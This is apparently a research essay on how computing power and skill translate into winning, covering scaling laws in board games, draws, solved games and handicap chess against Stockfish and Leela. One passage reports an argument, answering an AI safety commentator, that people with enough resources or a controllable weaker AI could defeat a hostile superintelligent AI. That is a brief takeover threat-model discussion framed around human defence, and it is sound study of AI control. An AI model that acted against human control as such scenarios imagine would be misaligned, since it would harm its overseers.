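The Elo formula converts a rating lead into an expected score, but it doesn't show how much more intelligence a player would need to gain that lead. Researchers can give a game-playing program ten times more computing power and measure how much better it plays, but they can't do the same with a human player's intelligence. Computing power is one of the main things AI developers buy to make their systems more intelligent, though it is not the same as intelligence.

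### Hex, Connect Four and Pentago

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Enlarging the board makes the game harder. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes, for different lengths of time, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The training used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing itself. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks during training, had each pair play 1,024 games, and fixed the top of the rating scale with a separate program that plays perfectly on these small boards.

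On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training stayed flat at first, then rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power, and flattened again once the programs played perfectly. With each step up in board size, perfect play took about seven times as much computing power, so the 9×9 board needed roughly 120,000 times as much as the 3×3 board.

Jones summarised the results as a rule that a program with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two games in three. This slightly understates the advantage. At 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power, doubling adds 150 points, which gives an expected score of 70 per cent.

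A program also uses computing power during a game to look ahead. On the 9×9 board, ten times more training let a program reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the computing power during play. Looking further ahead can bring diminishing gains. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a chess program for two and a half days and then varied how many searches it made per move. Going from 100 searches to 1,000 added 469 rating points, the next tenfold increase added 189, and the one after that 137. Part of the decline may come from running more searches in parallel at the higher search counts, which saves time but can weaken play.

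After Jones's work on Hex, Neumann and Gros ran similar experiments on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five tokens and rotate a quarter of the board at the end of each turn. They expressed the result as a power law:

playing strength ∝ C^α

A tenfold increase in the computing power used in training adds 400 × α Elo points. Neumann and Gros found an α of 0.55 in both games they studied, so a tenfold increase added 220 points, and a program trained with twice its opponent's computing power had an expected score of 59 per cent. Jones's results for Hex correspond to an α of about 1.3. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but suggested that it might come from the games or the design of the networks.

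When the networks trained for long enough that computing power was no longer the limit, strength grew as a power of the number of adjustable values in the network, with exponents of 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. The best network size grows as computing power raised to about 0.62 or 0.63, which is the exponent for computing power divided by the exponent for network size. With ten times the computing power, the network should therefore be about four times larger, and the rest of the increase should go to more training.

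### When a larger network plays worse

In a follow-up paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros looked for the cause of these laws in how often each position occurs. In ordinary text, the most common word appears about twice as often as the second most common, about three times as often as the third, and so on, a pattern called Zipf's law. Positions in Connect Four and Pentago follow a similar pattern because most games start with the same few openings and then branch into a huge number of rarer positions.

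The Connect Four networks predicted results best for the most common positions, although these were the hardest for a conventional program to solve. If networks learn positions roughly in order of frequency, each new position they learn comes up in fewer games than the last. That would help explain why steady progress needs ever larger increases in resources, but the authors do not yet have a complete theory linking the frequency of positions to Elo.

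In checkers and in Oware, a West African board game, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Both games remove pieces from the board, so many different games end in the same few simple positions, which become common in the training data. The largest Oware networks kept improving at these endings but lost some of what they had learned about openings, where good judgement matters more.

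This explanation has better support in Oware than in checkers, where the effect on the frequency of positions is harder to see. Even in Oware, removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem. The experiments still show that a developer can spend more on a larger network and get a weaker player.

### Does a natural problem cost more to improve on?

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) provides the most direct comparison between contests and natural problems. It collects historical records of performance and computing power in chess, Go and three areas of practical importance.

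| Task | Change with ten times the computing power | Data points | Variation explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 more Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 more Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | 22 | 94% |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 more points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 5 | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

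In all five cases, each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly the same improvement as the last, so steady progress required exponential growth in computing power. By this measure, the contests look much like the natural problems.

The figures for proteins and oil are the weakest. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to estimate computing power, and BP was the only one of four oil companies with usable data. Methods also improved in every area as computers got faster, so some of the improvement attributed to computing power in the table probably came from better methods. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer, though IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later.

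More recent work also shows how much methods matter. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board game in which players cannot identify each other's pieces. Ataraxos plays much better than an earlier program that fell short of top human players, and its training used about one five-hundredth as much computing.

The constant gains in the table cannot all continue. The average error in three-day temperature forecasts was 3.0 °F in 2017. At a constant gain, nine more tenfold increases in computing power would reduce it to zero, which is impossible because the atmosphere is chaotic. A curve in which each tenfold increase removes about 8 per cent of the remaining error fits the same records almost as well. On that curve, the next tenfold increase would remove about 0.24 °F, and each later one would remove less.

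Oil exploration resembles a contest in that BP had to keep improving just to maintain its success rate, even though the seabed does not respond to a company's methods. As companies used up the easy sites, BP's success rate with a given amount of computing power fell by an estimated 14 percentage points a year. To offset this decline, BP had to increase its computing power about tenfold every three years.

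For AI weather models, data may limit how much extra computing power helps. In *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026) found that models improved predictably with computing power until the two largest training runs, which fell short of the projected accuracy. They suspect that the models were running out of data or needed finer detail. In *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more training data helped more than a larger model did.

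A Hex program can use extra computing power to play more games and learn from them, but a weather model cannot use it to create more records of past weather. Board games have this advantage because they are easy to simulate, not because they involve an opponent.

### Elo ratings without an opponent

Single-player video games are simulated but have no opponent, so researchers can use them to separate the effect of simulation from that of an opponent. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained programs on two such games, Starpilot and Craftax. They had the programs play the same 1,024 levels separately, then calculated Elo ratings by comparing each pair of programs and counting the higher score on a level as a win. Ratings rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in computing power.

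These figures are very close to those for chess and Go. This may be partly a coincidence, because the number of points also depends on how much luck affects each game. But no program in this study faced an opponent that could respond, so a steady rise in Elo is not evidence that an adaptive opponent keeps the returns to computing power high.

Jones had already noticed one possible reason for such steady gains. The two-in-three rule is also what would happen if each player drew one random number for every unit of computing power and the highest number won. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other draws 100, the highest of the 300 belongs to the first player two times in three. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove the general result. The best of n independent attempts beats the best of m attempts with probability

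n / (n + m)

This holds for any task on which attempts never tie. It is the Bradley–Terry formula with the number of attempts as playing strength, so making ten times as many attempts always adds 400 Elo points.

The underlying improvement may still be tiny. Suppose each attempt receives a random score between 0 and 1. The best of 10 attempts averages 0.909, the best of 100 averages 0.990, and the best of 1,000 averages 0.999. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds only a ninth as much to the score as going from 10 to 100, but both steps add 400 Elo points. Elo can therefore keep rising even when scores are close to the maximum.

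Real AI agents did not keep up even this pace. Liu and colleagues gave four of them 14 open-ended problems, such as making a piece of code run faster, and let each agent process up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) per problem. Several agents at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but by the end all four were gaining less, so further tokens would have been better used on fresh attempts. By contrast, the strongest human entrants in programming contests lasting up to two weeks gained more from each doubling of their time as the contest went on.

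Together, these results give little reason to think that improvement takes less computing power in a contest than on a natural problem. The two differ more in how much the improvement is worth. A forecaster who removes another hundredth of a degree of error gains almost nothing, while a chess program that gains 242 Elo points on a rival of equal strength raises its expected score from 50 to 80 per cent.

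### Rich and poor developers

Whether a developer with more computing power can stay ahead also depends on how people measure ability. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argued that diminishing returns would eventually leave even the biggest spenders with little advantage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include those three, found that this is true only on some measures.

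In their model, a rich developer increases its spending on computing power exponentially while a poor one spends the same amount each year. Better chips and methods help both, so the poor developer's effective computing power also grows, but more slowly. If both start with C₀, after t years they have bᵗC₀ and aᵗC₀, with b greater than a and both greater than 1. If P(C) is performance with computing power C, the gap between them is

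P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

If P has an upper limit and never falls as C increases, the gap must eventually shrink to zero, because both developers approach the same level. A test scored from 0 to 100 per cent has such a limit.

When P has no upper limit, whether the gap closes depends on how fast P grows with C. If P grows in proportion to log C, as Elo does in these studies, the gap is proportional to t × log(b/a) and widens every year. If P grows far more slowly, in proportion to log log C, the gap settles at a constant. Fogelson and colleagues prove that, for measures that grow smoothly enough, the gap vanishes only if P grows more slowly than log log C.

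Chess shows how the same programs can converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose two developers' programs both start level with the best human player and gain 240 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power. The rich developer gets a tenfold increase every year and the poor one gets it every three years. Their expected scores would be:

| Years | Rich developer against the human | Poor developer against the human | Rich developer against poor developer |
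|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 61% | 72% |
| 2 | 94% | 72% | 86% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 99% | 99.99% |

The gap between the two programs' results against the human grows to more than 20 percentage points and then shrinks to one, while the rich developer's program keeps extending its lead when the two play each other. In real chess, the gap against humans has already grown and shrunk this way. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, and a more expensive computer adds almost nothing to the chance of winning. The lead between programs keeps widening only if ratings continue to rise. In Hex on a small board, the poor developer's program would eventually play perfectly too, and the rich developer's advantage would disappear.

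For many useful abilities, the same improvement can look small or large depending on how it is measured. If one AI system makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps and another on 0.1 per cent, their success rates per step differ by less than one percentage point. But if every step must succeed, and mistakes are independent, the first has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps and the second a task of about 693. A customer who needs long tasks done may therefore pay a great deal for the better system, even if the cheaper one would satisfy someone who needs only short tasks.

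Fogelson and colleagues warn that their theorem does not cover rewards that depend only on rank, because these depend on every competitor's ability rather than on one developer's computing power. If a government awards a contract to whichever system scores highest on a test, the rich developer can win every time, even as its lead shrinks towards zero. If chance also affects the scores, a rich developer with a tiny lead wins only slightly more than half of the contracts.

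## Can a contest run out of room for improvement?

In Hex on a small board, a developer with more computing power loses its advantage once its rivals' programs play perfectly too. Many other contests have a similar limit, and a theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928 describes it.

### What perfect play guarantees

Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers zero-sum games between two players who each have a finite number of strategies. A player may stick to one strategy or choose among several at random, with fixed odds. If V(p, q) is the first player's average payoff when the players follow plans p and q, then

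max over p of min over q of V(p, q) = min over q of max over p of V(p, q) = v

The left-hand side is the highest average the first player can guarantee, even against an opponent who knows the plan and responds as well as possible. The middle expression is the lowest average the second player can hold the first to. The theorem is that the two are equal, and game theorists call v the value of the game.

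If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, a player who always chooses rock is guaranteed only −1 per round, because the opponent can always play paper. Choosing each option a third of the time, which is equilibrium play, guarantees an average of 0, because any reply wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties the rest. A superintelligent opponent would do no better against this strategy than a child, provided the choices really are random. If a player instead chooses rock half the time and the other options a quarter each, an opponent who notices the pattern can gain 0.25 per round by always playing paper. More intelligence therefore helps only to the extent that the other player departs from equilibrium play.

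The guarantee holds only on average, so an equilibrium player can still lose a particular round. It fails outside two-player zero-sum games. With three players, two can combine against the third, and in a war or a price war, one side may accept losses to hurt the other.

### Games that computers have solved

When both players can see the whole board and nothing depends on chance, perfect play needs no randomness. In principle, a computer can work backwards from finished games to determine whether each earlier position is a win, a loss or a draw. Researchers call a game weakly solved when they know the result of perfect play from the starting position and have a practical strategy that achieves it.

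| Game | Possible positions | Result of perfect play | Year solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | about 10¹⁴ | First player wins | 1988 |
| Checkers | about 5 × 10²⁰ | Draw | 2007 |
| Heads-up limit Texas hold'em | about 3 × 10¹⁷ | Dealer gains a little on average | 2015 |
| Othello | about 10²⁸ | Draw | 2023 |

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (*Checkers Is Solved*, 2007) completed a computation that began in 1989 and paused for several years until computers improved. They worked out the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until every relevant line of play reached one of them. The forward search covered only a tiny fraction of all positions. To show that one side can avoid losing, a program needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves and can ignore the rest.

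Marion Tinsley, the strongest checkers player in history, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Neither he nor any stronger player could do better than draw against the finished program. The program does not always exploit an opponent's mistake, because the proof did not require it to.

Poker is harder for its size because players cannot see each other's cards. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presents an approximately perfect strategy for a two-player version with fixed bet sizes. The best possible counter-strategy gains, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the compulsory bet that sets the stakes) per hand. Someone who used that counter-strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

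Takizawa (2023) later showed in *Othello is Solved* that perfect play in Othello leads to a draw, as human experts had expected. Takizawa adapted one of the existing strong Othello programs to complete the proof on a supercomputer.

Chess and full-size Go, which is played on a board of 361 points, remain unsolved. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) points out that even counting their legal positions is difficult. According to *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026), researchers solved Go on the 5×5 board in 2003 and on most rectangular boards of up to 30 points by 2009.

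### Draws between strong chess players

Chess has not been solved, so the best evidence about its limit comes from how often strong players draw. In correspondence chess, players may take weeks over a move and can usually consult engines. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95 per cent of games between top-rated correspondence players end in draws, a far higher share than among weaker players.

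So many draws leave little to gain. If a share d of games ends in draws, a player who wins all the others scores

1 − d/2

If 95 per cent of games are drawn, a player who wins all the others scores 52.5 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of only 17 Elo points. The International Correspondence Chess Federation found that its leading players' ratings had stopped moving much, and in 2023 it adopted a rating system by Glickman that takes into account the link between players' strength and how often they draw.

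*Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (Qi, 2026) puts the share of draws in over-the-board games between elite players at 65 to 75 per cent. All 12 classical games of the 2018 world championship match were drawn, but the 2024 match had five decisive games. Qi argues that players' incentives matter as well as their accuracy. A player who needs only half a point can agree to a draw or repeat moves until the game is drawn under the rules. The share of draws therefore exaggerates how close elite players are to perfect play.

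Draws do not always become more common as play improves. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, had a deliberately weakened version of the Stockfish engine play itself at three strength settings. In the original experiment of 17,400 games, the share of draws rose from 1.1 to 12.8 to 16.2 per cent as the strength setting increased. When they repeated the experiment on a different computer, the shares were 18.8, 12.7 and 24.2 per cent. They had also rewritten the program that ran the games, so they could not tell whether the hardware caused the difference. These results come from weak engines, whose mistakes are partly random, and have less bearing on top-level play, where nearly all games are drawn.

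### What extra thinking time buys a chess engine

Engine tests show directly how much room for improvement remains. In October 2021 the computer-chess website rebel13.nl published matches between copies of the same engine in which one copy had twice as much time. The table shows how many Elo points the extra time gained.

| Engine | 1 to 2 seconds per move | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
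| Stockfish 14 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
| Fruit 2.1, a much weaker engine | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |

Stockfish 14 drew between 83 and 89 per cent of its games, while Fruit drew 36 to 44 per cent. Each figure is uncertain by perhaps ten or twenty points, so the rise from 15 to 24 is probably due to chance, but the difference between the engines is clear.

Stockfish's gain is small partly because of the starting position. According to the Stockfish project, games between top engines of similar strength are now nearly always drawn from a balanced opening. Testers therefore often start from positions in which one side has a clear advantage, and have the engines play each position twice, swapping sides. On Stockfish's scale, a side with a one-pawn advantage has a 50 per cent chance of beating an equal opponent. From such a position, a slightly better engine may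 win with the advantage and draw without it.

*Useful data*, a collection of the Stockfish project's measurements, shows how much the choice of openings matters. It compares Stockfish 17 with the older Stockfish 14 from two sets of openings, one deliberately unbalanced and the other more even.

| Openings | Stockfish 17's time per game | Lead with equal time | Lead when Stockfish 14 has 4 times as long | Lead when it has 8 times as long |
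|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 10 seconds | 165 | 42 | −18 |
| Unbalanced | 60 seconds | 164 | 88 | 46 |
| More even | 10 seconds | 108 | 11 | −15 |
| More even | 60 seconds | 72 | 19 | 7 |

Both engines also get an extra 1 per cent of their starting time for each move. In one-minute games, giving Stockfish 14 eight times as long instead of four gains it about 42 points from the unbalanced openings but only 12 from the more even ones.

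Whether the newer engine's advantage grows or shrinks in longer games also depends on how it is measured. To match Stockfish 17, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much thinking time in ten-second games and about 16 times as much in one-minute games. Yet from the more even openings, Stockfish 17's lead in Elo points falls by a third. Stockfish 17 is much more efficient at finding good moves, but in longer games both engines find enough of them to draw.

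Ratings of successive versions follow the same pattern. According to the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish gained 227 points between versions 12 and 18 in short games, but only 135 in very long ones. The engines are still improving. Stockfish 18 rated up to 46 points higher than version 17. Stockfish 19, also released in 2026, gained up to 44 more and won over three times as many pairs of games as it lost.

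Organisers of engine championships impose unbalanced openings for the same reason testers do. Chessdom lists 81 draws in the 100-game final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in early 2019. In the 2026 final, Stockfish won 41 games, drew 36 and lost 23. Engines became much stronger between the two finals, so the fall in draws probably reflects the choice of openings. Organisers can make extra skill count again by changing where the games start.

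### When everyone improves at once

Even when players do have room to improve, their ratings may not show it. The Elo system updates a rating after each game by

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

where K sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose one player has a rating of 1900 and another 1800, and both improve by 144 points' worth of skill. The difference between them is still 100 points, so the stronger player still scores 64 per cent, as the system expects. On average, neither rating moves.

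Ben-Moshe and Genesove found more draws but almost unchanged ratings after 2020. They could detect a shared improvement because chess has three possible results. If half of the extra draws (about four in every 100 games) replace a player's wins and half replace losses, the player's expected score changes by −2 + ½ × 4 percentage points, which is zero, so the extra draws do not change ratings.

Draws are extremely rare in Go, so the results may not change when all players improve together. Shin and colleagues, cited by Ben-Moshe and Genesove, used an engine to judge professional players' moves rather than relying on game results, and found that the moves had improved after strong AI programs appeared.

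The rise in chess draws was about as large in 165,000 games between pairs of players who met with the same colours both before and after the change, so it does not simply reflect who was playing. The timing also fits the September 2020 release of Stockfish 12, a chess engine about 130 Elo points stronger than its predecessor. The share of draws reached a new high that November and has mostly stayed above its earlier range.

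Ben-Moshe and Genesove do not treat this as proof that engines caused the change. The release came during the pandemic, when tournaments had largely stopped, and players may have returned with different habits. The data include results, but not moves or who used an engine. Better engines are the most plausible explanation, but other lasting changes during the break could have contributed.

### The paradox of skill

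When competitors improve, they may also become more alike. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould used this to explain why no baseball player in the American or National League has had a batting average of .400 over a season since Ted Williams in 1941. Gould argued that batters had improved, but that pitchers and fielders had too, which held the overall batting average down. He also argued that the gap between the best batters and ordinary ones had narrowed as everyone approached the limits of human ability.

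The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin calls the consequence the paradox of skill: as skill improves and becomes more uniform, luck decides more of the results. If skill and luck are independent, the variance of results (a measure of how spread out they are) is

variance from skill + variance from luck

Suppose skill has a standard deviation of 20 points and luck has a standard deviation of 10. Luck then accounts for 100/(400 + 100), or 20 per cent, of the variance. If the standard deviation of skill falls to 5, luck accounts for 100/(25 + 100), or 80 per cent, even though the amount of luck has not changed.

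The chess data offer only weak evidence that stronger players lost part of their advantage. Judged by their draws, players rated 1700 after the pandemic had gained the equivalent of 206 points, compared with 82 for players rated 2300. At an average rating of 2000, a player with a 200-point lead scored about 67 per cent, down from 70 before the pandemic. But among pairs who met both before and after the pandemic, the stronger player's expected score hardly changed.

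The paradox depends on skill becoming more uniform, which may not happen even if everyone improves. If the leading competitor improves faster than the others, skill decides more of the outcome. Even when luck plays a large role, more skill would still help a good deal against an equal rival, but players near the limit of a game can't find much more of it. In chess, which has no dice or hidden cards, players near that limit mostly draw, while in poker one of them still wins the money.

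### Contests that leave more room

A game without draws can reward a smaller advantage. A chess player can make several slightly inferior moves and still draw, while a Go player who finishes half a point behind loses. But the returns would still end once play was perfect. In Connect Four, the first player always wins with perfect play, so two perfect players who took turns going first would win equally often.

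Hidden information makes perfect play harder to find and gives players more to reason about, including what their opponents know. It does not remove the limit on improvement, as the solution of limit poker shows, and returns may still diminish long before players reach that limit. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) tested a program called Obscuro at Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. The program played 10,000 games against itself to test each doubling of thinking time. With an eighth of a second per move, it scored 56.4 per cent against the version with a sixteenth, a gain of about 45 Elo points. With 16 seconds per move, it scored only 52.3 per cent against the version with 8, a gain of about 16 points.

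Only 9 to 16 per cent of these games were draws, so draws cannot explain most of the decline. Obscuro may have been getting closer to the best possible play, or its search method may make poor use of extra time, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Greater intelligence most reliably keeps improving results in games so deep that players remain far from perfect. Go on a 19×19 board has vastly more positions than any computer could list, and a stronger program can keep finding moves that its rivals miss. Nobody knows how long this will continue, because nobody can measure the distance to perfect play in an unsolved game.

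### Why larger boards are provably harder

Complexity theory guarantees that some games never run out of difficulty, as long as the board can keep growing. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n³. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that no polynomial-time method can decide who wins from every position in generalised chess, which uses an n×n board and more pieces as n grows. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983 and for checkers in 1984.

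Fraenkel and Lichtenstein showed how to turn any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve in exponential time into a chess position that White can win exactly when the answer is yes. The conversion is quick, so a fast method for chess would give a fast method for all of those problems.

Some problems that a computer can solve have no fast method, as the time hierarchy theorem of 1965 shows. Consider a program that reads the code of another program, runs it on that code for an exponential number of steps, and then gives the opposite answer. No polynomial-time program can match its answers on every input, because the two must disagree when the input is the polynomial-time program's own code.

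None of this relies on an answer to the P versus NP question or on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long it takes to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. It does depend on the rules. The proof for chess leaves out the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. With that rule, games are much shorter, and nobody has proved that generalised chess cannot be solved in polynomial time.

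The theorem has very little bearing on ordinary chess because it describes how difficulty grows with the size of the board, while an 8×8 board has a fixed number of positions. Each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so there are fewer than 13⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10⁷¹) arrangements. A large enough table could list the best move in every one, although no real computer could store it. The theorem also covers perfect play from every possible position, including strange ones that would never arise between good players. Checkers is as hard as chess in this theoretical sense, but Schaeffer and colleagues still solved it on the 8×8 board.

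## How large a disadvantage can superior skill overcome?

Handicap games can measure how much extra skill is worth compared with other resources, whereas a game that starts level only shows which player is better. In handicap chess, the stronger player gives "odds" by starting without a piece. The handicap at which both sides score 50 per cent shows how much missing material a given lead in skill can make up for.

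### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing Stockfish 14 in 2023 with some of the engine's pieces missing. titotal put their own FIDE rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives a player that far behind about one chance in 1.3 million.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results | Rating points the handicap made up for |
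|---|---|---|
| Queen | 9 wins in 10 games | about 2,800 |
| Both bishops | 2 wins in 4 games | about 2,450 |
| Rook | 1 win and 1 draw in about 50 games | about 1,800 |

The last column applies the Elo formula to these scores. The figures are very rough because titotal played few games and the formula is unreliable across such large gaps.

titotal's main tactic was to exchange pieces. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three. Against an engine without its queen, a player starts with 39 points to 30, a lead of 30 per cent. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 to 18, a lead of 50 per cent. An extra rook helps less at first because it usually stays in its corner during the opening, while the engine attacks with nearly everything it has.

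A handicap is also worth less to weak players, who often lose the extra piece by mistake. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimated that an extra knight makes up for a gap of about 1,000 rating points for an International Master (rated roughly 2400), about 600 for a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old.

titotal used the experiment to answer Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared people fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that working out the details of the fight was pointless because the amateur should expect to lose. titotal replied that an amateur can beat even Stockfish with an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have a similarly large advantage in resources. A less intelligent AI that people could control might also help them defeat a more intelligent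 one.

### Engines trained for handicaps

Stockfish searches for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes, which approximates equilibrium play. But at queen odds, where the engine starts without its queen, it would almost certainly lose to such an opponent. If every move loses against perfect replies, the engine needs another way to find the move a person is most likely to answer badly.

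A group of volunteers has since adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, to play handicap games against people on the website Lichess. Kaufman, who helps run the project, writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the volunteers began with a setting called contempt, which makes Leela treat its opponent as weaker than itself. They then trained strong existing networks further on 100,000 to 500,000 games. In these games, Leela starts a piece down against a human-like network such as Maia, which learned from games between people. The two never swap colours, so the new network learns handicap play for one side and human play for the other.

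Leela's ordinary networks played worse the more pieces they were missing. When both bishops were missing, the network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the resulting weaknesses among its pawns, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024).

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, changed how Leela looks ahead. An ordinary search explores possible continuations and returns more often to moves that turn out well for the side playing them. Search-contempt always does this on Leela's turns, but on the opponent's turns it does so only for a fixed number of visits. After that, it picks the opponent's replies at random, in proportion to how often it had visited each one by then.

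Suppose Leela can play a quiet move that wins 20 per cent of the time, or set a trap that wins if the opponent falls for it and loses otherwise. After a short search, 40 per cent of the visits go to the mistaken reply. A longer ordinary search would find the correct reply and reject the trap. If the proportions of visits are frozen instead, the trap's estimated chance of success stays at 40 per cent, so Leela sets it.

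Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, extra computing power made the ordinary search worse at this task, because it began to choose moves as an engine would against an equal. At 20,000 positions per move, the difference between the two columns corresponds to roughly 450 Elo points. Modelling the opponent better can therefore help as much as a large increase in general strength. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 points against people online.

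Some of the bots' advantage comes from handling the handicap better, whoever the opponent is. In the forum discussion *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) disagreed with a player who thought that the bots' tricks would probably fail against other engines. Kaufman argued that the side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. The same reasoning supports titotal's tactic of seeking even exchanges when ahead in material.

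### The rating a person needs

In early 2024, a player rated about 1800 on Lichess could break even in games of moderate length when Leela started without its queen, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. Lichess ratings run higher than FIDE ratings. The bots have improved a lot since then.

The table below gives later estimates in FIDE ratings. The queen-odds figures come from the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, and the others from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. A time of 3+2 means the person has three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move.

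| Leela's handicap | Person's time | Rating needed to score 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1+1 | about 2550 |
| Queen | 5+0 or 3+2 | about 2350 |
| Queen for the opponent's knight | 3+1 | about 2600 |
| Rook | 3+2 | about 2900 |
| Two knights | 90+30 | about 2000 |
| Rook | 90+30 | about 2400 |
| Knight | 90+30 | about 2600 |

titotal won easily at queen odds with a rating of about 1100. Part of the difference between 1100 and 2350 probably comes from time pressure in blitz (games of a few minutes), but grandmasters' results at knight odds also suggest that the specialised training mattered. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, reports that an earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, won three games, drew eight and lost ten in three matches against grandmasters. An early version of the specialised Leela network then won 14 games, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster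 Aleksandr Lenderman, who had 15 minutes per game plus ten seconds per move.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered 300 dollars to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive games at queen-for-knight odds. Players at first had three minutes per game. Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games against strong opponents, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Grandmasters including Hovhannes Gabuzyan and Keith Arkell still did not come close to an even score. Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, lost more games than he won on the first day but finished with 20 points to Leela's 14. He credited his many earlier one-minute games against the queen-odds bot for his win, so people can learn to exploit a bot's weaknesses too.

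With smaller handicaps, Leela beat even the best blitz players. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 at knight odds, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. Other members of the world's top 50 had scored only 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version of the engine. At rook odds, Nakamura lost 9.5–4.5.

### Time to think

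On 29 November 2025, 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem to play the chess engine Leela, using real boards and entering their moves online. Each player had 90 minutes per game plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed and in up to 12 games at once. Leela started 31 games without a rook, of which it won 18, drew eight and lost five. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97 per cent on Lichess's measure of accuracy, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

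Leela's score corresponds to a rating of 2321, compared with 2909 in rook-odds blitz against top-50 grandmasters. The true difference may be smaller than about 600 points, because most of the players in Jerusalem were young and probably better than their ratings. A lower rating for Leela still makes sense, because the side with more material mainly has to avoid serious mistakes for a long time, and extra minutes help with that. In the queen-for-knight games, beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average.

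A forum critic of the queen-for-knight challenge objected that blitz games prove little because people overlook simple things when hurried. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, agreed that the bot's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games. Long games were harder to organise because strong players wanted larger prizes and cheating was harder to detect. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight long games at knight odds, winning two, losing one and drawing five, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

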